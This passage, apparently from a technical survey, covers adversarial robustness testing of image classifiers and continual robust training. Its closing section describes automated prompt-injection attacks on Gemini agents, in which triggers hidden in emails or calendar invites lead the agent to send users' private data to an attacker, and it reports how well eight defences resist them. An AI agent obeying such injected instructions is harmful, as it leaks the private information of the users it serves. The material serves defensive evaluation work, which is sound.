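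A transfer attack avoids the changing part of the defence. The tester attacks the fixed model underneath and submits the resulting images to the full system. AutoAttack returns the original image whenever its attack fails, so if the fixed model is fairly robust, most of the transferred images are unaltered. Croce and colleagues measured the effect on a defence by Kang's group, whose base model had 53.9% robust accuracy. The defended system scored 60.9% on images from AutoAttack, an apparent improvement, but 52.2% on images from Auto-PGD that kept the most damaging change found, even when it had not fooled the base model.

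Decision-based attacks such as RayS need only the system's final answers, so gradient masking does not affect them. They usually need thousands of queries and can miss weaknesses that a working gradient attack would find. They are most useful for checking whether the gradient attack works. The random search served this purpose in the earlier example of the detector that rounded its features.

### A test plan for a selector with three defences

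For each model in the intrusion example, the tester should search for a damaging input among those that the selector would send to that model. The table compares this with testing each model alone, starting from $(0.7,\,0.4)$ with a budget of 0.2. The detector misses the connection if the score is zero or less.

| Model | Lowest score when tested alone | Lowest score on inputs the selector sends it |
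|---|---|---|
| A | −0.10 | Just above −0.05 |
| B | −0.20 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The attacker can fool model B only if the connection's duration is 0.4 or less, and the selector sends all such connections to model A or C. The attacker has to fool model A instead, even though model B looks weakest when tested alone.

In a larger system, let $g_d(x)$ be the probability that the selector assigns to defence $d$, and $L_d$ that defence's loss. The tester can run a separate search for each defence:

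$$\max_{\delta\in S}\Big[L_d(x+\delta,y)+\lambda\log g_d(x+\delta)\Big].$$

The first term rewards changes that fool the defence, and the second rewards changes that make the selector choose that defence. The best balance is unknown in advance, so the tester tries several values of $\lambda$. A selector made of decision trees, as in SAGE, has no usable gradient. The tester can train a neural network to imitate it for the search, then check every result on the real selector.

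A full test on 1,000 malicious connections could have these steps.

| Step | Settings | Passes per connection |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer attacks from the undefended model and each defence | 4 models, 100 steps | 800 |
| Search for each defence with the selector included | 3 defences, 3 values of $\lambda$, 100 steps, 5 restarts | 9,000 |
| Random search using only the system's answers | 10,000 queries | 10,000 |

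At the 10,000 passes a second assumed earlier, this takes about 33 minutes. If a defence is random, the tester also needs to average the gradient steps and should submit each final input about 50 times. Every search has to stay within the rules for possible traffic.

Suppose the system still detects 700 connections under the transfer attacks, 640 under random search and 560 under the search that includes the selector, but only 530 when the attacker can use all three. The tester should then attack each defence alone with the same effort. If the best single defence detects 550, the selector has made the system more complicated without improving it.

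### Nine defences retested in 2022

Croce and colleagues tested nine defences that change the input or the model at inference time, choosing the attack to suit each one. The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percent, at a budget of 8 brightness steps except where noted. The last column compares the time per image with that of the base model.

| Research group | Reported | Retested | Base model alone | Time |
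|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alfarra | 79.2 | 66.6 | 66.6 | 8× |
| Wu | 65.70 | 61.0 | 63.0 | 46× |
| Mao | 63.83 | 58.4 | 59.4 | 407× |
| Kang | 57.76 | 52.2 | 53.9 | 2× |
| Hwang | 52.65 | 43.8 | 49.3 | 40× |
| Yoon | 69.71 | 33.7 | 0.0 | 176× |
| Qian | 65.07 | 12.6 | 7.7 | 4× |
| Chen (2 brightness steps) | 34.5 | 5.6 | 0.0 | 59× |
| Shi | 51.02 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 518× |

Chen's group originally reported 50%. Croce and colleagues obtained the 34.5% when they repeated that group's test on their own copy of the defence.

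The largest drops in robust accuracy came from fairly simple changes to the attack. Yoon's defence adds noise to the image and then removes it in ten steps. Yoon's group had attacked it with BPDA, although every step was differentiable. Croce and colleagues computed the real gradient and averaged it over 200 runs, which reduced robust accuracy to 33.7%. Against Shi's purifier, they kept BPDA but averaged the gradients at the intermediate and final images, so the attack pushed the whole sequence towards a wrong answer.

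Five of the defences started from a robust model, and none improved on it. Four did worse than their base model, but for Wu, Mao and Kang the difference was at most two points, which could be chance in a test of 1,000 images. Mao's result also came from an attacker who could alter every image in a batch. The 5.5-point loss for Hwang's defence is more convincing. The four defences that started from weak models added some protection, but even Yoon's 33.7% is well below the 44.0% that the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues achieves under AutoAttack without any slowdown.

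Croce and colleagues recommend testing the full defence with strong gradient attacks, using BPDA and averaging where needed, as well as transfer attacks and several black-box attacks. They also advise testers to design an attack for each defence, and to be suspicious if that attack is less effective than a standard one, as happened in the original tests by Mao's and Hwang's groups. They still consider such defences promising, provided that researchers weigh any gain in robustness against the extra computation.

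### Purification with diffusion models

Much of the later work concerns DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and then uses a diffusion model to remove both the noise and the attacker's change. Its developers reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, using an approximate gradient because the exact one needed too much memory. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, questioned whether the usual attacks suited such defences. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites later estimates of 46.84% and 45.83%.

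In *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, Du, Hill and Cai (2026) computed exact gradients by saving the image after each purification step and recalculating the other intermediate values when needed. This roughly doubled the computing time but kept GPU memory use constant. They attacked 510 CIFAR-10 images, averaging each gradient over 20 runs, and classified each altered image from 50 purified copies. The table shows the robust accuracies in percent.

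| Purifier | BPDA | Exact gradient |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 86.08 | 41.76 |
| Diffusion model with discrete steps | 76.47 | 35.48 |
| Energy-based model | 49.80 | 6.08 |

DiffPure's robust accuracy was 42.75% under Auto-PGD with exact gradients. The energy-based purifier, which takes 1,500 steps, fell from a reported robust accuracy of 54.90% to 6.08%. These two figures come from slightly different networks, because Du and colleagues retrained the purifier with a smoother activation function so that they could compute its gradients. But BPDA gave similar results on both versions, so most of the fall is probably due to the better attack.

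How testers score random runs also affects the result. When Du and colleagues attacked the same 60 images three times and scored each with one purification, DiffPure's robust accuracy ranged from 48.33% to 58.33%. With 50 purifications, the range narrowed to 55.00–58.33%. They also criticise tests that count an attack as successful as soon as one run gives a wrong answer. *DiffAttack* (2023), an earlier paper on attacking diffusion purifiers, reported 46.88% for DiffPure. Du and colleagues measured 61.57% against the same attack using their own scoring.

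The right score depends on how the service works. An altered image that fools 40% of runs will usually fail against a combined answer from 50 runs. If the service uses one run per request, an attacker with three independent attempts has a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. Averaging over runs in a test can therefore make a service look safer than it is if the service itself doesn't average.

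*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) gave the attacker the random values used by the purifier. It concludes that such purifiers protect mainly by using randomness to avoid effective attack directions, and do little to remove the attacker's change. Attacks outside the usual budgets may do more damage. *TARO* (2026) tested DiffBreak, an attack that makes smooth changes resembling natural variation in images, and measured 0.0% robust accuracy for a version of DiffPure. TARO's own purifier resisted better, but that result comes from the paper that proposed it.

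Papers on new defences still test them with approximate attacks. *NADD* (2026) uses inexact gradients where it cannot compute full ones. *PurSAMERE* (2026) tests its purifier with up to 200 steps of BPDA, but more steps do not correct a gradient that points in the wrong direction. *CLIPure* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2025) reports 91.1% on CIFAR-10 for a purifier that works on a model's internal representation of the image. That figure was measured with AutoAttack, which its developers did not design for defences that change at inference. An operator should treat such figures as provisional until someone has attacked the full defence with exact gradients.

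### Robust Feature Inference

Some of the benefit may be available without changing anything for each input. Singh, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Feature Inference*, alter a trained network once, before deployment. They pass the training data through the network and find the main directions in which its last layer of features varies. Each direction $u_i$ gets a score for each class $c$:

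$$s_c(u_i)=\lambda_i(\beta_c^\top u_i)^2,$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the amount of variation in that direction and $\beta_c$ holds the network's final weights for the class. The method keeps the highest-scoring directions for every class and removes the rest from the final weights. The network stays the same size, so inference takes no longer.

On a CIFAR-10 network with adversarial training, this raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 59.53% to 60.72%, or 61.02% with the best number of directions. Adding Alfarra's defence to the same network instead lowered robust accuracy to 58.70%, and adding Kang's lowered it to 57.23%. All these figures are well above DiffPure's under exact gradients, although DiffPure was more accurate on unaltered images.

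The gain may be smaller than it looks. FAB, one component of AutoAttack, reduced the altered network's accuracy to 60.21% and 60.38% in the two settings. The full suite should lower accuracy at least as much as any of its components, so if the separate FAB test used the same version as the suite, the gain is at most 0.85 points. Singh and colleagues also tried a version that recalculates the directions from the test data. It did slightly worse than the fixed version on three of four adversarially trained networks, so adapting to the test data did not clearly help.

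### Defences that monitor sequences of queries

A defence can also respond to the series of queries an attacker sends. In *The Adaptive Arms Race*, Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues (2023) studied attackers who see only the predicted label. The attacker starts from an image of the desired wrong class and gradually makes it resemble the image to be misclassified, while checking that the label stays wrong. The defence compares each query with earlier suspicious ones and, if they are too similar, returns the second most likely class. This misleads the attacker without revealing the detection.

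The table shows the success rates, in percent, of two attacks on CIFAR-10, HopSkipJump and BAGS, after 5,000 queries. Each attack was tested in its original form and in an adaptive form that learned its settings by training against the defence. In the last row, the defence had also learned its similarity threshold through training before the adaptive attacks trained against it.

| Defence | HopSkipJump, original | HopSkipJump, adaptive | BAGS, original | BAGS, adaptive |
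|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 5 | 100 |
| Blacklight | 15 | 78 | 0 | 98 |
| Misleading answers, fixed threshold | 7 | 85 | 0 | 93 |
| Misleading answers, learned threshold | 0 | 2 | 0 | 30 |

A tester who ran only the original attacks would have concluded that Blacklight and the fixed threshold worked well. The learned threshold did much better, and accuracy on harmless images stayed within about 0.3 percentage points of the original 91.69%. When attack and defence learned at the same time, HopSkipJump's success rate reached 23% in the attacker's best case.

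The experiment used only 100 pairs of images, so the true rate could be as high as about 3% even where the observed rate was 0%. All the attacks aimed for a particular wrong class, which is harder than causing just any error. The harmless queries were separate images with added noise, so the test did not measure how often the defence would mislead a user who sends successive frames of a video.

### Whether a changing defence raises the attacker's costs

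Many real attackers know less than a white-box test assumes and can send only a limited number of queries, so a defence that fails such a test might still be useful against them. Croce and colleagues also suggest that the defender's extra computation could be an advantage if it forces the attacker to do even more computation.

The extra computation alone is unlikely to deter many attackers. Against a fixed classifier, 20-step PGD takes 40 passes. If purification multiplies the computation per pass by 176, and the attacker averages over 20 runs, the attack needs the equivalent of about 141,000 passes, or 14 seconds on the GPU assumed earlier. A thousand attack images would take about four hours. A service with a million requests a day would need nearly five extra GPU-hours daily for purification, whether or not anyone attacked it.

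Limits on queries are a better argument for such a defence, and experiments by Tsingenopoulos and colleagues support it. They counted an attack as successful if the Euclidean size of the change was at most 3, six times the limit of 0.5 in comparable tests by Du and colleagues. With no defence, adaptive HopSkipJump reduced the average change to 3.14 after 1,000 queries and 0.39 after 5,000. Against a defence that gave misleading answers with a fixed threshold, the average change was still 3.61 after 2,000 queries and 2.12 after 5,000. Adaptive attackers usually defeated this defence, but even so it more than doubled the number of queries they needed to reach a change of a given size. But Rashid and Such needed fewer than 80 queries to evade most of their moving target defences on one malware dataset, so the benefit depends heavily on the defence and the data.

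An experiment could show whether the changing defence works better than the best fixed one for a particular service. The fixed defence would have a larger network so that both use the same amount of computation. Independent attackers would try to fool both defences, with limits of 1, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries. Some would see only the answers, some would also know that the defence changes, and some would know its full design except for its random values. All could use substitute models and several accounts. The researchers would measure the success rate at each limit, the attackers' time and computing costs, and the errors on harmless inputs.

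Detecting a fall in the success rate from 40% to 30% would take about 350 target inputs for each defence, at the usual 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of finding a real difference. The attackers would also need time to study the defence and try again. If the changing defence still forced them to make many more queries, it would have made attacks harder. If the difference disappeared once they knew how the defence worked, it would provide protection only while its design stayed secret.

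## Adding a newly discovered attack without losing protection against earlier ones

An operator who learns of a new attack can fine-tune the deployed model on it instead of relying on a defence that adapts to each input. But training a neural network on new material often destroys some of what it learned before, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. The model can lose its resistance to earlier attacks in the same way, and attackers may then reuse them.

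*Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) sorts ways to prevent forgetting into three families. Regularisation adds a penalty that keeps the model's parameters or outputs close to their earlier values. Replay mixes old examples into the new training data. The third family gives each new task its own parameters, which is difficult when the model has to answer within a strict time limit. All three have to balance learning the new attack against remembering the old ones.

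### Two permitted losses and a grace period

Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, doubt that one model can resist every present and future attack. They cite a comparison in which the best defence had 3.3% robust accuracy under the most damaging attack. They therefore propose judging defences by how quickly they recover as well as by how much they resist, and call one version of this goal continual adaptive robustness.

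Let $K(t)$ be the set of attacks that the defender knows at time $t$, and $x_a$ the input $x$ as altered by attack $a$. In the form given by *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, the deployed model $\theta_t$ must satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{a\in K(t)}L(\theta_t,x_a,y)\Big]\le
\begin{cases}\delta_{\text{unknown}} & \text{within } \Delta t \text{ of a discovery}\\ \delta_{\text{known}} & \text{at all other times.}\end{cases}$$

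The left-hand side is the average loss when the attacker uses the most damaging known attack on each input. If the loss counts errors, this average equals one minus the union accuracy. The higher limit $\delta_{\text{unknown}}$ applies during the grace period $\Delta t$, which gives the defender time to update the model.

Suppose an operator requires a union accuracy of at least 35% but accepts as little as 15% for 24 hours after each discovery, so $\delta_{\text{known}}=0.65$ and $\delta_{\text{unknown}}=0.85$. The dates and limits in the timeline below are invented, but the accuracies are real CIFAR-10 results from the same paper. The $\ell_2$, StAdv and $\ell_\infty$ attacks were described earlier, and Recolor shifts the image's colours.

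| Date in 2026 | Event | Known attacks | Required union accuracy | Deployed model's union accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March | The operator releases a model hardened against $\ell_2$ | 1 | 35% | 69.8% |
| 13 April | A research group publishes StAdv | 2 | 15% | 31.3–48.2% |
| 14 April | The grace period ends with an updated model in service | 2 | 35% | 55.8% |
| 8 June | The operator's security team finds that $\ell_\infty$ changes work | 3 | 15% | 15.3% |
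| 9 June | The grace period ends with a second update in service | 3 | 35% | 35.7% |
| 7 September | A research group publishes Recolor | 4 | 15% | 35.5% |
| 8 September | The grace period ends with a third update in service | 4 | 35% | 34.9% |

The third update misses the requirement by a tenth of a point, although the previous version met the requirement and already classified 72% of Recolor images correctly without training on them. The difference between the two versions is small enough to be due to chance, but the operator gained nothing from the update. Testing the deployed model against a new attack first can avoid unnecessary retraining.

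In this definition, the grace period starts when the defender learns of an attack. If an intruder had found the $\ell_\infty$ weakness on 8 May and kept it secret, they could have exploited it for a month before the period began. The 2024 version keeps a separate list of attacks the attacker knows, and applies the higher limit to any the defender has not discovered. An operator cannot directly measure how well a model withstands undiscovered attacks, but can estimate it by holding some known attacks out of training and testing the model on them.

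The simplest way to meet the lower limit is to retrain from scratch on all known attacks after each discovery, but this needs a long grace period. The operator could instead deploy a defence designed for unforeseen attacks and never update it. That takes no time, but the loss would stay high permanently.

### Fine-tuning with and without earlier attacks

Continual robust training, the method tested by Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, falls between these two options. It starts with adversarial training against one attack for 100 passes through the training data. When a new attack appears, the operator fine-tunes the current model for ten passes at a much lower learning rate. The researchers compared three ways of choosing which attack to use during fine-tuning.

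- Newest attack only: the model trains on the newly discovered attack and no other.
- Worst attack: the trainer runs every known attack on each image and uses the most damaging result.
- Sampled replay: the trainer draws one known attack for each batch, with a probability proportional to the model's recent loss under that attack. If the losses under three attacks are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.8, the probabilities are 20%, 27% and 53%. Croce and Hein developed this method for a narrower set of attacks.

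The last two methods replay earlier attacks, but the operator does not have to store old attack images because the trainer can use each attack's code to generate new ones against the current model. Running every attack on each image takes longer as the list grows, whereas sampled replay takes about the same time however many attacks there are.

### A penalty on changes to the scores

To reduce forgetting further, the researchers added a penalty when an attack moves the model's raw scores. Let $h_\theta(x)$ be the list of scores for image $x$, and $\delta_i$ the change that the chosen attack makes to training image $x_i$. The regularised training problem is

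$$\min_\theta\;\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big[L(\theta,x_i+\delta_i,y_i)+\lambda\max_{\delta\in S}\big\|h_\theta(x_i+\delta)-h_\theta(x_i)\big\|_2\Big].$$

The penalty is the greatest distance that an allowed change to an image can move the model's scores, multiplied by a strength $\lambda$. The researchers estimate this maximum with a single optimisation step to save time. The penalty compares one model's scores on altered and unaltered images, whereas the penalties in RCAT compare different models.

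A mathematical bound motivates the penalty. Suppose a classifier gives an image scores of 4, 1 and 0. One attack changes them to 3, 2 and 0, a distance of about 1.4, and another changes them to 2, 2 and 1, a distance of about 2.4. By the triangle inequality, the two sets of attacked scores can be at most about 3.9 apart. If the loss can change only at a limited rate as the scores change, the losses under the two attacks must also be close. Averaged over many images, the losses differ by at most a constant times the sum of the largest distance for each attack, plus an allowance for sampling error. Resistance to one attack should therefore carry over better to another if neither can move the scores far.

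The bound gives only partial support for the method. It limits the gap between two losses, but both could still be high. For example, a classifier that gave every image the same scores would have no gap but be useless. Training directly reduces the distance only for the attacks it uses, and a new attack may still move the scores a long way. The bound also compares two attacks on a single model, so it does not guarantee that an updated model will keep the earlier model's resistance.

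In the initial training on $\ell_2$ attacks, a penalty of strength 1 raised accuracy on attacks the model had not seen, from 2.08% to 48.23% under StAdv, from 44.94% to 65.46% under Recolor, and from 28.41% to 34.00% under $\ell_\infty$. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 91.17% to 89.43%. The $\ell_\infty$ gain was the smallest but the best tested, because the researchers used AutoAttack for $\ell_\infty$ and a single 20-step attack for each of the other two. A stronger version of StAdv might reduce the 48.23%.

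Penalising random noise instead of optimised changes takes less computation and also helped in initial training. During fine-tuning, however, it often lowered union accuracy, so the optimised penalty is the better choice there.

### Forgetting over a sequence of four attacks

The table shows percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the researchers fine-tuned only on the newest attack. The last column covers the attacks introduced so far.

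| Latest attack in training | Penalty | $\ell_2$ | StAdv | $\ell_\infty$ | Recolor | Union accuracy, known attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_2$ | No | 69.70 | 2.08 | 28.41 | 44.94 | 69.70 |
| StAdv | No | 45.45 | 54.50 | 6.09 | 41.98 | 41.05 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | No | 70.53 | 11.17 | 41.63 | 63.46 | 7.95 |
| Recolor | No | 66.47 | 3.93 | 29.60 | 69.03 | 2.49 |
| $\ell_2$ | Yes | 69.84 | 48.23 | 34.00 | 65.46 | 69.84 |
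| StAdv | Yes | 62.22 | 61.50 | 21.40 | 70.87 | 55.04 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | Yes | 69.15 | 47.33 | 42.08 | 68.62 | 36.66 |
| Recolor | Yes | 61.58 | 25.77 | 27.43 | 69.26 | 19.20 |

Fine-tuning on $\ell_\infty$ cut accuracy under StAdv from 54.50% to 11.17% without the penalty, and from 61.50% to 47.33% with it. The resulting models are, respectively, the specialised and stabilised models from the earlier comparison of defences. Forgetting during this step explains why the specialised model is so weak against StAdv.

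The same update restored resistance to the $\ell_2$ attack, which had fallen to 45.45% after training on StAdv. The attack learned in this update is similar enough to the $\ell_2$ attack that training on one helps against the other. Forgetting therefore depends on what the model learns next as well as on how much it learns.

The penalty slowed forgetting but did not stop it. After the Recolor update, the regularised model's accuracy under StAdv had fallen to 25.77% and its union accuracy to 19.20%. Replay made a larger difference. Sampled replay ended with a union accuracy of 29.44% without the penalty and 34.92% with it.

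### Update time and retraining time

The next table compares models trained on all four attacks. For the models trained from scratch, the last two columns are the same because these models must be retrained from the beginning whenever an attack is added.

| Method | Unaltered images | Average over attacks | Union accuracy | Total hours | Hours after the last discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, worst attack | 84.30 | 54.18 | 37.44 | 61.09 | 61.09 |
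| From scratch, average over all attacks | 87.77 | 54.50 | 30.39 | 51.55 | 51.55 |
| From scratch, one random attack per batch | 86.32 | 54.27 | 30.76 | 13.15 | 13.15 |
| Fine-tuning, sampled replay with penalty | 87.62 | 58.85 | 34.92 | 26.86 | 3.35 |
| Fine-tuning, worst attack without penalty | 83.64 | 57.71 | 36.02 | 26.75 | 8.45 |

Initial training took 17.17 of the regularised sequence's 26.86 hours, before anyone had discovered the later attacks. The three updates took 3.47, 2.87 and 3.35 hours, and only these times count towards the grace period. The table shows a lower total for training from scratch with random attacks, but it covers only one training run. Repeating that run after each of the three discoveries would take about 34 hours, compared with less than 10 for the updates.

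The training times are only a rough guide, because the same initial training is listed as 17.17 hours in one of the researchers' tables and 11.15 in another. The times for training from scratch also count only the hours up to the best version, and an operator would have to train for longer to know which version was best.

Fine-tuning on the worst attack had slightly higher union accuracy than the regularised method for almost the same total time, and it needed no penalty. However, its last update took longer, and its accuracy on unaltered images was four points lower. The operator could choose either method with a 24-hour grace period, but only the regularised updates would finish within a six-hour one. The operator would also have to reproduce the new attack and run the release tests in that time, and AutoAttack alone would take more than an hour at the speed assumed earlier.

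Two variations improved the regularised method. Fine-tuning for 25 passes instead of ten raised the final union accuracy to 36.83%, but each update took about seven or eight hours. Applying a stronger penalty, and applying it to the features that feed the network's last layer rather than to the scores, raised the final union accuracy to 37.15%, close to the 37.44% from full retraining. Each of these updates took about three hours, but accuracy on unaltered images fell to 83.94%.

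Whichever method the operator uses, the release gate still has to count negative flips after each update.

### Other datasets and starting attacks

Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues repeated the experiment on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, and ImageNette, which has ten classes of larger ones. They also tried the attacks in a different order, starting with $\ell_\infty$, then StAdv, Recolor and $\ell_2$. The table shows the final union accuracy over all four attacks, in percent.

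| Dataset | First attack | Sampled replay | Sampled replay with penalty | Worst-attack fine-tuning | From scratch, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_2$ | 29.44 | 34.92 | 36.02 | 37.44 |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$ | 37.23 | 38.24 | 41.48 | 37.44 |
| CIFAR-100 | $\ell_2$ | 10.57 | 8.11 | 14.55 | 18.74 |
| CIFAR-100 | $\ell_\infty$ | 15.83 | 15.96 | 18.61 | 19.15 |
| ImageNette | $\ell_2$ | 36.31 | 42.62 | 41.40 | 55.31 |
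| ImageNette | $\ell_\infty$ | 50.55 | 51.95 | 54.19 | 55.31 |

The penalty clearly improved union accuracy in two of the six cases, by 5.48 points on CIFAR-10 and 6.31 on ImageNette. In three others it added between 0.1 and 1.4 points, and on CIFAR-100 with $\ell_2$ first it lowered accuracy by 2.46 points. Two runs of the same training from scratch on CIFAR-100 differed by 0.41 points, so the smallest gain may be due to chance.

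Every fine-tuning method did better on all three datasets when the initial training used $\ell_\infty$ attacks. An operator cannot control which attack someone discovers next, but can often choose which known attack to train on first. In most cases in these experiments, that choice mattered at least as much as the penalty. The researchers say that how to choose the first attack is an open question.

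Training from scratch performed best on CIFAR-100 and ImageNette in both attack orders. On ImageNette with $\ell_2$ first, it beat the regularised updates by 12.7 points. Full retraining took 14.6 hours, while the last update took about half an hour. An operator could release the quick update within the grace period and replace it when full retraining has finished.

Even the best CIFAR-10 model in the table fails on more than half of the images if the attacker can choose among four attacks. Results were much worse when the researchers tested ten models, each trained on a single attack with or without a penalty, against twelve kinds of attack. Penalties raised the union accuracy (the share of images classified correctly under every attack) of a model trained on $\ell_2$ attacks from 0.10% to about 6%, and the best of the ten models reached 8.36%. Fast updates can repair a particular weakness,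 but these experiments give no reason to expect strong protection against an attacker with many options.

### Separate parameters for each attack

Continual robust training changes the same parameters for every attack. *Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing for Continual Adversarial Training* (Wang, Wang and Qian, 2025) instead adds parameters to CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions, and leaves the original ones unchanged. The system adds a shared set of small modules, called experts, that process image features. Each new attack gets its own router, a single network layer that selects and weights the experts. Later training does not overwrite the older routers, so the system should lose less of its protection against earlier attacks.

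The experts still change with each attack, so protection against earlier attacks could weaken. To limit this, the system saves the parameters of the most active experts after each stage and averages them with the current ones when the next attack is added. A separate network chooses the router for each image, since images come without a label showing which attack, if any, altered them. To train this network without storing old images, the system keeps the mean and covariance of the features from each earlier stage and generates artificial features from them.

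On ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they trained the system on seven attacks in turn. After the last round, its accuracy under each attack was between 60.71% and 64.14%. On average, this was about six points higher than the best earlier method in their comparison. Accuracy under the first attack, FGSM, was only 3.4 points lower than under the last.

These figures measure accuracy against each attack separately, so they are not comparable with the union accuracies above. The share of images classified correctly under all seven attacks could be much lower than 60%. The first three attacks in the sequence, FGSM, BIM and PGD, are also closely related, so forgetting is less likely than in a sequence that alternates between pixel changes and bent images. As with the defence selectors discussed earlier, a realistic test also has to attack the network that chooses the router.

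*Adversarial Robust Memory Based Continual Learner* (2025) addresses the related problem of learning new classes or tasks over time while remaining robust. It reports that adversarial training makes a model forget earlier tasks faster. Adding classes to a hardened classifier may therefore require more replay than adding them to an ordinary one.

### When the operator has only a few examples

Continual robust training needs code that can generate the new attack on any training image. The operator may have such code within hours of a research group publishing an attack, but after a real intrusion may have only a few altered inputs, without their correct labels or the original versions. Dai and colleagues call recovery under these conditions adversarial resilience. They suggest that people could label some of the examples or a generative model could approximate the originals, but they leave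 both as open questions.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Under Data Scarcity*, studied updates with only a few attack examples at each stage. Their method pushes unaltered images further from the decision boundaries and generates artificial features to represent earlier attacks. They report better accuracy than existing methods on ImageNet-1K and CIFAR-100, both with and without attacks. The method reduces the number of examples an operator needs, but the operator still has to notice the attack and collect them.

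Training on examples from live traffic also lets an attacker influence the update. *Catastrophic Learning* (2026) describes six poisoning attacks on models that learn continually. The planted data is meant to interfere with later updates as well as the current one. Operators can avoid this risk by generating attack images from trusted training data. Those who have to learn from captured examples should quarantine the examples first and, where possible, use them to reconstruct the attack instead of adding them directly to the training set.

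## Continuous attack testing of language models and agents

Developers of language models also work in a cycle of finding an attack, repairing the weakness and testing again. Besides the model's weights, an agent has a system prompt (standing instructions from the application's designer), tools, documents that it retrieves as it works, and often filters that check its inputs and outputs. A change to any of these can alter the agent's resistance to attack, so each change creates a new version to test.

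### What counts as a new version

The table shows how much a single change can matter. The Gemini figures come from a Google DeepMind study, *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The figures for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 come from the model's system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests, as reported in The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The figures for xAI's Grok come from a study by the network company Cisco, as reported in SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*.

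| Part changed | Change | Attack success before (%) | Attack success after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Gemini 2.5 replaces Gemini 2.0 in an email agent | 99.8 | 53.6 |
| Prompt | A calendar agent on Gemini 2.0 gets a warning not to reveal private data | 100 | 10.8 |
| Tools | Gemini 2.5 uses a calendar instead of email | 53.6 | 94.6 |
| Retrieved documents | An email agent on Gemini 2.0 receives plain text instead of structured data | 72.2 | 95.2 |
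| Filters | A browser agent on Claude Opus 5 gets two added safeguards | 3.7 | 0 |
| Settings | Grok 4.1 Fast has its reasoning mode switched on | 88.3 | 43.5 |

An operator can give each combination of model, prompt, tools, filters and settings its own version number, and start a test whenever the number changes. Retrieved documents change too often for this, so it is more practical to retest when the agent gains access to a new kind of source, such as emails from strangers. Operators who rent a model from another company also need scheduled tests, because the supplier may update the model without changing its name.

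### How Google DeepMind attacks Gemini

Google DeepMind runs automated attacks continuously against past, current and future versions of Gemini. Its researchers found the first successful prompt injections by hand, but manual testing could not keep up with model development.

Shi and colleagues describe scenarios in which a user asks the agent to summarise an email or calendar invitation written by an attacker. The text contains hidden instructions, which the researchers call a trigger. The attack succeeds if the agent makes a tool call that sends the user's private information to the attacker. A program checks whether the call contains the right information in the right format. The attacker knows neither the information nor the earlier conversation, so a good trigger has to work in many conversations.

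The study combines three kinds of private information (passport numbers, social security numbers and password reset tokens) with two text formats and two tools to make 12 scenarios. Each scenario has 2,000 synthetic conversations, some used to develop triggers and the rest held back for testing. The reported success rate is the best trigger's rate on 500 held-back conversations.

Each attack algorithm proposes a trigger, tries it in a batch of conversations, scores the agent's responses and uses the scores to improve the trigger. The algorithms differ in how they do this:

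- Actor-Critic uses one model to write triggers and another to suggest improvements, based on how probable the harmful tool call was.
- Beam Search adds random fragments of text to a trigger and keeps those that make the call more probable.
- Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) sees only the agent's responses. It scores each by how many edits would turn it into the harmful call.

In every scenario, at least one algorithm found a trigger that worked against Gemini 2.0 without defences in more than 70% of test conversations. TAP needed fewer than 5,000 queries each time, and a highly successful trigger cost less than $10 to make. These tests covered the model alone, without the additional safeguards in Google's products.

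### Fixed and adaptive attacks on eight defences

Shi and colleagues then added eight defences to Gemini 2.0, one at a time. They attacked each defended model with triggers developed against the undefended model, then with triggers developed against the defended model itself. The table shows the percentage success rate of the best of the three algorithms when the attacker tries to get a passport number from the calendar agent.

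| Defence | How it works | Trigger developed without the defence | Trigger developed against the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | The prompt describes prompt injection and gives examples | 67.6 | 98.4 |
| Spotlighting | Markers run through the retrieved text, and the prompt says not to trust instructions there | 75.2 | 82.4 |
| Paraphrasing | Another model rewrites the retrieved text | 77.4 | 95.2 |
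| Warning | A final instruction says not to reveal private information | 5.8 | 10.8 |
| Perplexity filter | A filter rejects text that a language model finds improbable | 99.8 | 75.0 |
| Self-reflection | The same model checks for an attack | 44.2 | 66.2 |
| Retrieved-data classifier | Another model checks whether the response follows instructions in the retrieved text | 68.2 | 14.8 |
| User-instruction classifier | Another model checks whether the response fits the user's request | 0.4 | 3.0 |

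Adaptive attacks did better against six of the eight defences. The largest change for a single algorithm was in Actor-Critic's success rate against spotlighting, which rose from 18.0% to 82.4%.

The older triggers worked better than the adaptive ones against the perplexity filter and the retrieved-data classifier. Shi and colleagues suspect that some defences mislead the search for adaptive triggers, much as gradient masking does in image classifiers. An attacker can try both kinds of trigger, so each defence should be judged by the higher figure in its row. The retrieved-data classifier therefore lets through at least 68.2% of attacks, but a tester who ran only the adaptive attacks would have reported 14.8%.

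The warning and the user-instruction classifier did best, but the warning may stop the agent from sharing private information when the user wants it to. Every attack tested needed only one extra tool call, and Shi and colleagues expect the warning and the classifiers to be less effective against attacks that need several.

### Fine-tuning Gemini on successful attacks

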